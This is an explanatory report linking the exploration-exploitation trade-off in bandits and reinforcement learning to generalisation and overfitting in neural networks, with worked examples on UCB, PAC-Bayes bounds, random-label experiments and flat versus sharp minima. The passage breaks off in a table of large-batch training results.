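# The exploration-exploitation trade-off in neural networks and its link to generalisation and overfitting

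## Exploration, exploitation and overfitting: the basic ideas

The exploration-exploitation trade-off is a problem for any system that has to act while it is still learning. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence. Exploration means trying other options to learn about them or find better ones. A learner that only exploits may settle on a mediocre option, while one that keeps exploring gives up reward it could have had. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1930s. It is now a standard topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring.

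Neural networks have a problem that looks similar. A network learns from a finite set of examples, and people then use it on cases outside that set. It generalises if it performs well on data or situations that played no part in training. It overfits if it improves on the training data but gets no better, or gets worse, on new data. An overfitted network resembles a learner stuck on a mediocre option, since both have settled on something that looked good on the evidence at hand. The evidence on whether more exploration makes networks generalise better differs a good deal from one kind of system to another.

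### Two arms

The simplest setting for the trade-off is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently (Slivkins, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2019). In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward, a number that measures how well the choice turned out. The learner's rule for choosing is its policy. In general, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in larger problems it is often a neural network.

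Suppose there are two arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. The learner tries each arm twice and is then greedy, always pulling the arm with the higher average reward so far. Arm A has now been pulled 100 times and has given a reward of 1 on 60 of them, which matches its true rate. Arm B's true rate is 80%, but both of its trial pulls gave 0, which had a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of happening. B's average is zero, and A's can never fall that low because A has already given a 1, so the learner never goes back to B. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves a general result for arms with rewards of 1 or 0: if a greedy learner starts with one pull of each arm and at least one arm gives a 1, it permanently abandons every arm that gave a 0.

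The mistake loses an average of 0.2 in reward per pull, the difference between 0.8 and 0.6. Researchers measure such losses by regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a) that of the arm pulled in a given round, then regret after T rounds is T × μ* minus the sum of the μ(a). Here regret is about 200 after 1,000 pulls and 2,000 after 10,000, so it grows in proportion to the number of pulls, which is the fastest rate possible. The risk of neglecting B is also higher than 4%, because B wins exactly one of its two trial pulls 32% of the time. Its average is then 0.5, and the greedy learner ignores it for as long as A's running average stays higher.

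Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an even starker example. One option always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. The learner tries each once and then chooses greedily. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its only trial, and the learner chooses the worse one from then on.

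The greedy learner has also made a false generalisation about B's rewards from two observations. The error is permanent because the learner's own choices prevent it from collecting the data that would correct it. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses this problem for learners that fit one model across all the arms. Some false models correctly predict the reward of one arm, the decoy, but wrongly rank it best. If the first few samples from the other arms happen to agree with such a model, the learner pulls only the decoy from then on. Every later reward fits the model, even though the model is still wrong about the arms the learner no longer pulls.

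Foster and Rakhlin attribute the greedy failure to partial feedback. If the learner could see what every arm would have paid in every round, it would soon discover B's true rate whichever arm it pulled, and greedy choice would do well. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with the right answers, is similar because the examples do not depend on the learner's guesses. The analogy between the stuck gambler and the overfitted network is therefore imperfect, because the gambler is short of data after it stopped collecting them, whereas the network was given a finite set.

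### Rules that keep exploring

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the learner pulls the arm with the best average with probability 1 − ε and explores by pulling an arm at random with probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are two arms, B gets a pull about once in twenty rounds even while its average is zero. Four straight wins would lift that average to 0.67, above A's. But the random pulls never stop. Once the learner has rightly settled on B, it still pulls A on 5% of rounds, which lowers its average reward by 0.01 per round. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that a constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to the number of pulls. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of that number if ε shrinks as one over the number of pulls so far. However, setting this schedule requires knowing in advance roughly how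 far the best arm is ahead of the second best.

Upper-confidence rules direct exploration to where the learner knows least. The version that Auer and colleagues named UCB1 gives each arm a score, its average reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where t counts all pulls so far and n counts the pulls of that arm. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score. In the example t is 102:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
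| Pulls of this arm (n) | 100 | 2 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| √(2 ln 102 / n) | 0.30 | 2.15 |
| Score | 0.90 | 2.15 |

The rule now favours B by a wide margin, so the learner tries B again. B would have to lose ten more times in a row before the rule went back to A, and an arm that wins 80% of the time has about a one in ten million chance of doing that.

The square-root term measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data accumulates. It does not measure the randomness of a single pull of B, which would remain even after a million pulls. The formula comes from a standard inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of n pulls falls short of the true mean by c or more is at most e^(−2nc²). Substituting √(2 ln t / n) for c gives t^(−4), which at t = 102 is about one in 100 million. An arm's true mean is therefore almost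 certainly no higher than its score. B's score of 2.15 is above 1, the most any arm can pay, so at this level of confidence two losing pulls don't rule out any possible value of B's true mean.

Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 also grows only logarithmically, even when the gap between the arms is unknown. For two arms with a gap of 0.2, their bound is about 40 ln n, or some 370 after 10,000 pulls, against 2,000 for the greedy learner stuck on A. The bound is loose, and below roughly 1,500 pulls it is higher than the stuck learner's regret. They also ran the rules on seven sets of arms for 100,000 pulls each. Epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε, tuned separately for each set, almost always performed best, but it got worse quickly when poorly tuned. A refined upper-confidence rule came close to it in most cases without that tuning.

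Deliberate exploration is not always worthwhile. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that when there are very many arms, a learner can achieve near-optimal regret in the worst case by drawing a random subset of them and playing greedily within it. This is plausibly because wrongly discarding one good arm matters little when the subset holds others nearly as good.

### Where the ideas came from

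William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, posed the problem in 1933 for medical trials, which should yield useful data while giving as few patients as possible the worse treatment. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, restated it as a game with two coins of unknown bias, in which each head wins a dollar. One rule he analysed keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents. For coins as good as arms A and B, his formula gives a loss of about 7 cents per toss. He then showed that another rule makes the loss per toss approach zero. The player tosses whichever coin has the better average so far, except for forced tosses of each coin at scheduled times, which become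 increasingly rare.

March (1991) did much to spread the two terms outside statistics with *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. He wrote that systems that only exploit are likely to end up "trapped in suboptimal stable equilibria". In his simulation, an organisation has 50 members and an official code, each with a set of beliefs about 30 facts. Members learn from the code, and the code is updated from the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is. The organisation ended up with more correct beliefs when members adopted the code slowly, because their beliefs then differed for long enough to improve the code.

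### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. For an image classifier, the input is the pixels and the output is a score for each possible label. The training error is the network's average error on the examples it learns from. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random sample of the examples, computes how the error on that sample would change with each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The weights w become w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the error on the sample and η is the step size. The same 1952 paper by Robbins describes a precursor of SGD, a procedure he devised with Sutton Monro for finding the dose of a treatment that produces a given average response. The procedure adjusts the dose a little after each noisy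 observation, in steps that shrink over time.

Weight decay is a common addition that penalises large weights. The step becomes w − η(g + λw) for some small constant λ, so every weight shrinks towards zero unless the gradient g counteracts the decay. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which is traditionally used to stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

To find out whether a network generalises, practitioners split their data into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as how strong the weight decay should be or when to stop training, and keep the test set aside until the end. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the data used for training or selection and performance on new data.

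The third set is necessary because using data to choose between models also fits the choice to that data. Robbins described the same problem in statistics. An experimenter who keeps sampling, and stops as soon as the results pass a significance test, is certain to pass it eventually even if there is no effect. He added that this can happen without any intent to deceive, since the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person".

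Memorisation, the storing of individual training examples instead of a rule that covers them, need not be overfitting. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of the nearest-neighbour method, which stores the entire training set and gives each new case the label of the closest stored example. Its training error is always zero, yet under mild conditions its predictions on new cases become good as the data grow. With limited data, the quality of its predictions depends on whether distance between examples is measured in a way that is relevant to the task.

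### Networks that fit random labels

The classical account explains generalisation by limits on the functions a learner can express. In the simplest version that Foster and Rakhlin present, a learner picks whichever of M functions best fits N examples. Its expected error on new data then exceeds that of the best of the M functions by at most about √(ln M / N). The bound is tighter when M is small because, with fewer functions, there is less chance that a poor one fits the examples well by accident.

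Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image classifiers are restricted in this sense. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result, leaving the training settings as they were. With random labels there is nothing to learn. They expected training to stall or at least to slow down substantially. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. These are the results for a network of the Inception type with about 1.6 million weights:

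| Training labels | Random crops | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | yes | no | 100% | 89.31% |
| True | no | yes | 100% | 86.03% |
| True | no | no | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | no | no | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could even fit pictures made of pure noise.

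The classical bound is uninformative for a network that can produce any labelling of N images in ten categories. Such a network can represent at least 10^N functions, so the bound is about √(ln 10), or 1.5, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Regularisation does not explain the good generalisation either. In the table, weight decay changes test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, once for the worse, and random crops (a way of varying the training images) add about three. Without either, the network still classifies more than 85% of new images correctly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation can help, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

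They also randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards that of guessing. A network trained only on true labels and one trained on a half-corrupted set are both perfect on the images whose labels stayed true, but the first is far better on new images. This bears most directly on the question of search, because it shows that many settings of the weights fit the same data perfectly, with the same training error, and that some of them generalise much better than others. Fitting the data is therefore not in itself overfitting. The question is which of the perfect fits the training procedure reaches, and why. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as unexplained.

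Training on random labels can also help a network learn a later task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first learned random labels for one set of CIFAR-10 images and then trained on new images. The first task helped with the second in some settings and hurt in others, because the later layers of the network had become too specialised. When the two tasks come from different domains, such as mathematics and law, the effect of training in one on performance in the other is called cross-domain transfer, which can also be positive or negative.

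### What a learning system searches

"Exploration" in a neural network can refer to three different searches, one of which is the search through weights. SGD has information only about the error near its current weights, so exploitation means stepping downhill from there. Exploration comes from anything that moves SGD off that path, mainly the random sampling of training examples. One hypothesis is that this noise favours flat minima, which are weight settings around which the training error rises slowly in every direction.

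A reinforcement learning agent's policy determines which situations it meets, and therefore which data it learns from. An agent explores more if its policy has high entropy, meaning that it spreads probability widely over the possible actions. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists the inability to explore a large environment completely among the root causes of poor generalisation in such agents.

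The remaining kind of search is over finished candidates, such as trained models, programs or answers to a problem. A person or an automated system produces many of them, scores each on a validation set or with some other check, and keeps the one that scores highest. Exploiting means refining the best candidate so far, and exploring means trying something unlike it. A wider search is more likely to include a really good candidate, but it is also more likely to include a mediocre one with a lucky score, and the two can't be told apart by score alone.

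## The mathematics the two trade-offs share and where it differs

A learner can give each option a probability instead of committing to one. It must then decide how much of the probability to concentrate on whichever option looks best. The theories of overfitting and reinforcement learning give the same formula for this, but the two problems differ in ways the formula does not show.

### One formula for fitting and choosing

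Suppose a learner has a set of hypotheses h, such as different settings of a network's weights. Each has a training loss L(h), here the share of training examples it gets wrong. Before seeing the data the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability π(h), and afterwards it must choose new probabilities ρ(h). If only training loss mattered, it would put everything on the hypothesis with the lowest loss. A charge for moving away from the prior holds it back. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

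KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln[ρ(h)/π(h)]

The learner then minimises expected training loss plus the charge:

Σ ρ(h)L(h) + (1/λ) KL(ρ‖π)

A large λ makes movement cheap. (This λ has nothing to do with the weight-decay constant.) The solution is

ρ*(h) = π(h)e^(−λL(h)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π(h)e^(−λL(h)) over all hypotheses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms of the solution gives L(h) = (1/λ)[ln π(h) − ln ρ*(h) − ln Z]. With this substituted for L(h), the quantity to be minimised becomes (1/λ)KL(ρ‖ρ*) − (1/λ)ln Z. The second term does not depend on ρ, and the first is smallest, at zero, when ρ equals ρ*. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits the result to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general. Bayes' rule is a special case: if the loss is the average negative log-probability that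 a hypothesis gives to the n training examples, then λ = n yields the ordinary posterior.

In reinforcement learning, the options are actions or whole sequences of actions, and the learner maximises expected reward minus α times the divergence of its policy from a reference policy. Reward is loss with the sign reversed, so the same proof gives each option a probability proportional to its reference probability × e^(reward/α), with λ = 1/α. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) work this out for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Their reference policy is the model before reward training, and they interpret the result as a Bayesian update in which the reward serves as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps.

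Take three hypotheses with training losses of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30 and a uniform prior:

| λ | α | Loss 0.10 | Loss 0.12 | Loss 0.30 | Expected training loss | Divergence from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 35% | 29% | 0.166 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 51% | 42% | 7% | 0.122 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.102 | 0.733 |

Three actions with average rewards of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70 would get the same percentages. At λ = 10 the learner gives little weight to the worst hypothesis and similar weights to the other two. At λ = 100 it also strongly favours the best hypothesis over the second best, although they differ by only 0.02.

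α is called the temperature, by analogy with physics, where heat spreads particles over more states. As α approaches zero, the policy becomes greedy, and as α grows without limit, the policy approaches the reference. If the reference is uniform over K actions, the divergence equals ln K minus the policy's entropy, −Σ ρ ln ρ, so penalising divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. The resulting rule is called Boltzmann exploration. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, lists it as a slightly more sophisticated alternative to epsilon-greedy because it tries promising actions more often than hopeless ones.

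### How much data a high λ needs

PAC-Bayes bounds show how λ should depend on the amount of data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the bounds limit the expected loss on new data of a learner that spreads its probability over hypotheses. Let R(h) be the loss of hypothesis h on new data, and suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new data. The first bound that Alquier proves holds for every distribution ρ at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

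Σ ρ(h)R(h) ≤ Σ ρ(h)L(h) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ

The first two terms on the right are what the learner above minimises, so for any fixed λ the exponential formula also gives the lowest bound. The third term allows for the possibility that a hypothesis does better on the training examples than on new data by chance. Multiplying its loss by λ in the exponent magnifies this chance advantage as well as any real one. To get the term, Alquier starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the average of e^(λ(R−L)) over possible training sets by e^(λ²/8n). He averages this over the prior, uses the variational result above to pass from the prior to any other ρ, and divides by λ.

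For the three hypotheses, with δ = 0.05, the bound on expected loss comes out as follows:

| λ | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 0.12 |

Values above 1 are uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. For M hypotheses with a uniform prior, the standard choice is λ = √(8n ln(M/δ)), which is about 57 for 100 examples and 572 for 10,000. A learner should therefore become greedier in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, because a given difference in error rate is less likely to be due to chance when there are more examples. The two best hypotheses made 10 and 12 mistakes on 100 examples, and if they err independently, chance alone typically shifts that difference of 2 by four or five. On 10,000 examples they made 1,000 and 1,200 mistakes, and chance typically shifts that difference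 of 200 by only about 44.

A bound that rises with λ does not prove that performance gets worse, however. With only three hypotheses, there is little chance that one fits the training data well by luck, and Alquier shows that picking the one with the lowest training loss has as good a guarantee as the best λ gives. Overfitting becomes severe when the set of hypotheses is rich. Suppose each input has one of two labels and the set contains every possible way of labelling all inputs, with equal prior probability. However well a learner fits the training data, the hypotheses it favours are evenly split on any new input, so its expected error there stays at 50%. Its expected training error is 1/(1 + e^(λ/n)). With 100 examples this is 47.5% at λ = 10, 26.9% at λ = 100 and almost zero at λ = 1,000, and all of this improvement is overfitting. With 10,000 examples and λ = 100, training error is 49.75%,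 so the same λ causes almost no overfitting. When λ/n is small, the gap between training error and error on new inputs is close to λ/(4n), which is also the sum of the second and third terms of the bound.

The image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained could also fit any labels, yet they generalised well from the true ones. Their training must therefore strongly favour some labellings over others, and in this framework the prior represents that preference. For a learner that settles on a single hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)), which is small if the prior favoured h. So a high λ is dangerous only when the prior spreads its probability over too many bad rules.

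### PAC-Bayes analysis of bandits

A bandit learner cannot compute a training loss for every arm, because it sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls. In *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm and enter zero for the other arms. If an arm had a 10% chance of being pulled, its reward counts tenfold. This weighting makes the estimates correct on average, but estimates for rarely pulled arms vary widely. Their policy therefore reserves a minimum probability ε for every arm. It distributes the remaining probability in proportion to e^(γ × estimated reward), so γ has the same role as λ.

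In Seldin and colleagues' theorem, γ grows as the cube root of the number of rounds t, and ε shrinks as one over that cube root. With two arms, γ is about 7 after 1,000 rounds and 66 after a million, while each arm's guaranteed share falls from 6.3% to 0.63%. They proved that, with high probability, regret then grows no faster than K^(1/3)t^(2/3) for K arms, apart from logarithmic factors. This is slower than the regret of a stuck greedy learner, which grows in proportion to t, but the bound is much weaker than the best bounds known at the time. They wanted a tool for problems with richer structure, in which a learner has to control the complexity of its model while it explores.

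They gave an example of such a problem. A web page shows each visitor one of several advertisements and can use information about the visitor to choose. Using all of it from the start would give a model so complicated that learning it would take far too many trials. Seldin, Auer and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits*, proved a bound for this setting, with N kinds of visitor and K advertisements. Apart from constants and a term for the confidence level, the expected regret in the next round is at most

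√(complexity/(tε)) + ln(1/ε)/γ + Kε,

where the complexity is N × I + K(ln N + ln K). The quantity I is the mutual information between visitor and advertisement, which measures how much the choice of advertisement depends on who the visitor is. Suppose the page knows which of 10,000 towns each visitor comes from and has 20 advertisements. A policy that shows everyone the same one has a complexity of about 240, while one that makes full use of the town has about 30,000. The learner pays only for the information it uses, so it can have access to the town without having to make use of it.

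The first term limits the gap between how good the policy looks on past data and how good it actually is. The second falls as the policy gets greedier, but a greedier policy also tends to depend more on the town, which raises the first. The third is the cost of the reserved pulls. Because the first term contains t × ε, more exploration affects it in the same way as more data, and halving ε raises the allowance for overfitting by about 40%. Seldin and colleagues believed that ε did not belong in this term. They attributed its presence to a crude estimate of the variance in their proof, and pointed to their own experiments with ordinary bandits. If ε did belong there, it would be the most direct mathematical support for a link between exploration and generalisation.

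### Who collects the data

The same formula can have different consequences for the two kinds of learner because a bandit learner's choices determine what data it gets, whereas a supervised learner's do not. A supervised learner keeps scoring even a hypothesis it gives almost no probability, so that hypothesis can recover when more data arrives. A bandit learner gets no new data on an arm it has stopped choosing, like arm B in the earlier example, so setting λ too high can do permanent harm. Seldin and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from a fixed batch of recorded data involves no exploration trade-off.

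This difference reverses the value of uncertainty. Suppose one treatment has cured 700 of 1,000 patients and a newer one 6 of 8. Hoeffding's inequality gives these limits for the true cure rates, each with 95% confidence:

| | Observed rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older treatment | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Newer treatment | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1 |

An upper-confidence rule would give the next patient the newer treatment, because it ranks options by the upper limit. A cautious health service that had to choose one treatment permanently, without learning anything further, would rank them by the lower limit and choose the older one. A learner that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound does the same, since an upper limit on loss is a lower limit on reward. Optimism suits exploration because trying an overrated option soon reveals the mistake. Fixed data allow no such correction, so a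 learner that favours uncertain options will tend to choose ones that look better in the data than they really are.

Some algorithms build the bonus directly into the reward. In *EUBRL* (2025), an agent's reward for an action depends mostly on its epistemic uncertainty when that is high, and mostly on the estimated reward once the agent is confident.

### Random variation and the search for information

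The temperature formula contains no such bonus. With averages of 0.60 and 0.00 and a temperature of 0.1, a learner using it would choose the second arm about once in 400 rounds, whether the average of zero came from two pulls or two million. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a simple problem to show how much reward this can lose. Of N actions, the first always gives a reward of 1. The second always gives either +2 or −2, but the learner does not know which. Each of the others gives slightly less than 1. The best plan over more than a few rounds is to try the second action once. If it gives −2, the learner has lost 3 compared with the first action and never needs to try it again. If it gives +2, the learner can repeat it and gain an extra 1 in every later round.

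Boltzmann exploration rarely makes this one trial. If the learner considers both possible rewards equally likely, the second action has an expected reward of zero and looks like the worst choice. If there are 100 actions and the other 99 each give a reward of 0.9, the policy picks the second action about once in 245 rounds at temperature 1, and about once in 800,000 at temperature 0.1. Raising the temperature further doesn't solve this, because even a completely random policy picks the action only once in 100 rounds on average and wastes nearly all its other choices.

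Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, also uses randomness but draws it from the learner's uncertainty. In each round the learner picks a possible world at random, according to how probable it considers each one, and takes the action that would be best in that world. In this problem it tries the second action half the time until it knows which world it is in. Its worst-case expected regret is 3, the lowest any algorithm can achieve. O'Donoghue and colleagues also show that a small change to the exponential formula, made to account for uncertainty, yields an algorithm with good guarantees.

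Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues proved in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) that Boltzmann exploration is suboptimal in bandits under any schedule that only raises or only lowers the temperature. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) reports that agents relying on the exponential formula can need exponential time to solve even small problems. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) calls both Boltzmann exploration and epsilon-greedy "undirected". These methods can still work well where exploration is not the main difficulty, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge.

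The entropy of a trained policy does not show how thoroughly training explored. A language model trained only to maximise reward ends up giving all its probability to the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if training had explored every possible text perfectly, because the objective has a single best answer. The divergence penalty keeps the final model varied by changing which policy is best.

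### Generalisation as an aid to search

Houser (2023), in *How generalization relates to the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, argues that a searcher can balance exploring and exploiting only because it generalises, whereas this report has so far treated generalisation as something that exploration might improve. His model is a foraging animal. Food tends to lie in patches, so many species travel in long, fairly straight lines until they find some, then slow down and search nearby. This makes sense only if the animal treats food in one place as a sign of food in the next. Otherwise it would have to learn about each place separately, and a large territory has too many places for that.

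Houser describes this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the values of similar options as correlated. It has three adjustable numbers. The first, the length-scale, determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance, which corresponds to generalisation. The second multiplies the uncertainty about each option, and the result is added to the option's expected reward, as in an upper-confidence rule. The third, the temperature, controls how much random variation there is in the choice.

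A common choice for the correlation between two locations is e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them and ℓ is the length-scale. Suppose every location starts with an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the animal finds a value of exactly 1 at one spot. If the length-scale is two steps, the estimate for a spot one step away becomes 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Four steps away, the estimate is 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The animal has therefore learned a good deal from one visit about places it has never been, and the standard deviations show where it would learn most from another.

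On this view, better generalisation makes exploration more efficient, so a correlation between the two would not show that exploring causes generalisation. Generalising does not always help the searcher, as the decoy arms in structured bandits showed. Its usefulness depends on whether the assumed similarity matches the real one.

The model also separates random variation from the search for information, and Houser cites evidence that the brain does too. In one experiment, using magnetic stimulation to disrupt an area at the front right of the brain reduced people's directed exploration but not their random exploration. Houser's account of how the capacity evolved is more speculative. He predicts that the search strategy depends on connections between the hippocampus and the midbrain dopamine system, but nobody had yet tested this with his model.

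### Childhood and dreams

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that a long, protected childhood lets humans explore first and exploit later. She compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that starts at a high temperature and gradually cools. In the standard version, the algorithm accepts a change that raises the loss by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is the temperature. It can therefore escape a poor solution early on, while T is high, and it settles into a good one as T falls.

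Two of Gopnik's experiments correspond to the two sides of the mathematics. In the first, children and adults saw blocks placed on a box that lit up for some of them. Both groups began by assuming that single blocks set it off. When the evidence indicated that only combinations did, children were substantially better than adults at working this out. Everyone had seen the same evidence, so the groups differed in how they fit the data. In the formula above, lowering λ alone would have kept the children closer to their initial assumption. The difference is not clearly one of temperature, because a less rigid prior would explain the result just as well, and Gopnik writes that general assumptions become harder to overturn as they gain support with age.

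In the second experiment the participants collected their own data. They chose which blocks to put on a machine, knowing that some would earn a reward and others would cause a loss. The blocks that caused losses combined two particular features, such as being black and striped. After one bad result, adults typically avoided every block that shared a single feature with the losing one, for example all the black ones, so they never discovered that black spotted blocks earned rewards. They had fallen into the greedy learner's trap. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule, so in this experiment exploration did lead to a better generalisation, though it also led to some losses.

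The broader claim about age is less settled. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) describes one line of work in which random exploration declines between ages four and nine, and another in which older children explore more broadly while younger ones repeat themselves. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) adds that simulated annealing makes no predictions about the learning mechanism or how it might change after infancy.

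*The Overfitted Brain* (Hoel, 2020) starts from overfitting instead. A day's experiences resemble one another, so a brain that learns from them risks fitting them too closely. Engineers often counter this in neural networks by corrupting the training inputs with noise, and Hoel proposes that dreams evolved to do the same. That would explain why dreams are sparse and strange and seldom replay actual events. He too draws the comparison with simulated annealing.

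Hoel's evidence comes from existing studies. Playing a game such as Tetris for hours is one of the surest ways to dream about it, and those dreams do not replay particular games. Overtraining on a visual task makes people worse at it, and sleep restores their performance but time alone does not. In a test of memory for word pairs, sleep did little for direct recall but made the memories more resistant to interference from competing pairs. The last two findings concern sleep as a whole, so they cannot show that dreaming is responsible, and *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a proposal. Even if Hoel is right, dreams provide no new information about the world. They would help in the way that noise helps a network trained on fixed data, whereas the preschoolers learned the rule by trying the blocks that the adults avoided.

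## An image classifier trained with noisy gradient steps

Training an image classifier on a fixed set of pictures involves searching only among settings of its weights. Many researchers believe that the noise from SGD's random sampling helps networks generalise by moving them out of sharp minima and into flat ones. There is good evidence that the noise has this effect on small tasks, but much less evidence that it explains why networks generalise.

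### Flat and sharp minima

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which varies more smoothly than the share of images misclassified. If the network gives an image's correct label a probability p, the loss on that image is −ln p. The training loss is the average over all training images, and the loss landscape is the graph of the training loss as a function of the weights. For a large network, the landscape has many valleys where this loss is close to zero.

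Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d in some direction raises the loss by about ½λd², where λ is the curvature in that direction. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if λ is 100, but by only 0.005 if λ is 1. The minimum is sharp in directions where λ is large and flat where it is small. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports that in trained networks a few eigenvalues are large and the great majority lie near zero. Even a sharp minimum is therefore sharp in only a small share of these directions.

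One reason to expect flat minima to generalise better is that the loss on new images has a similar landscape to the training loss, but with its valleys in slightly different places. If the valley floor is 0.1 away in the direction above, the extra loss on new images is 0.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.005 at the flat one. An older argument, from 1997, is that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits to specify, which makes the solution simpler. PAC-Bayes bounds provide a third argument. Around a flat minimum, a learner can spread its probability over a wide region of weights without raising its expected training loss much, which keeps the divergence from a broad prior small. According to *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026), Dziugaite and Roy used this robustness to obtain informative bounds for networks with random weights.

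### Why the noise grows with η/B

Each SGD step uses a batch of B training examples and a learning rate η. The batch gradient is an average of B individual gradients, so its variance around the full gradient is proportional to 1/B. The step multiplies the batch gradient by η, so the step's variance is proportional to η²/B. Moving a given distance down the slope takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. The variance that builds up over that distance is therefore proportional to η²/B × 1/η = η/B. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles this variance.

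Huang and Deng's review compares SGD noise to a temperature that regulates exploration and exploitation. The comparison is loose because the temperature in the exponential formula is the same for every option, whereas SGD noise depends on the current weights and tends to be strongest in the steepest directions. SGD therefore may not settle into the distribution the formula gives.

### Large batches and sharp minima

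Larger batches let many processors share the work of each step, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way often did worse on new data. To find out why, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, five times at each batch size. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1) and searched for the highest training loss in that range. Sharpness is the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. For a network whose loss is close to zero, a sharpness of 900 means the loss can rise to about 9.

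| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
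| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
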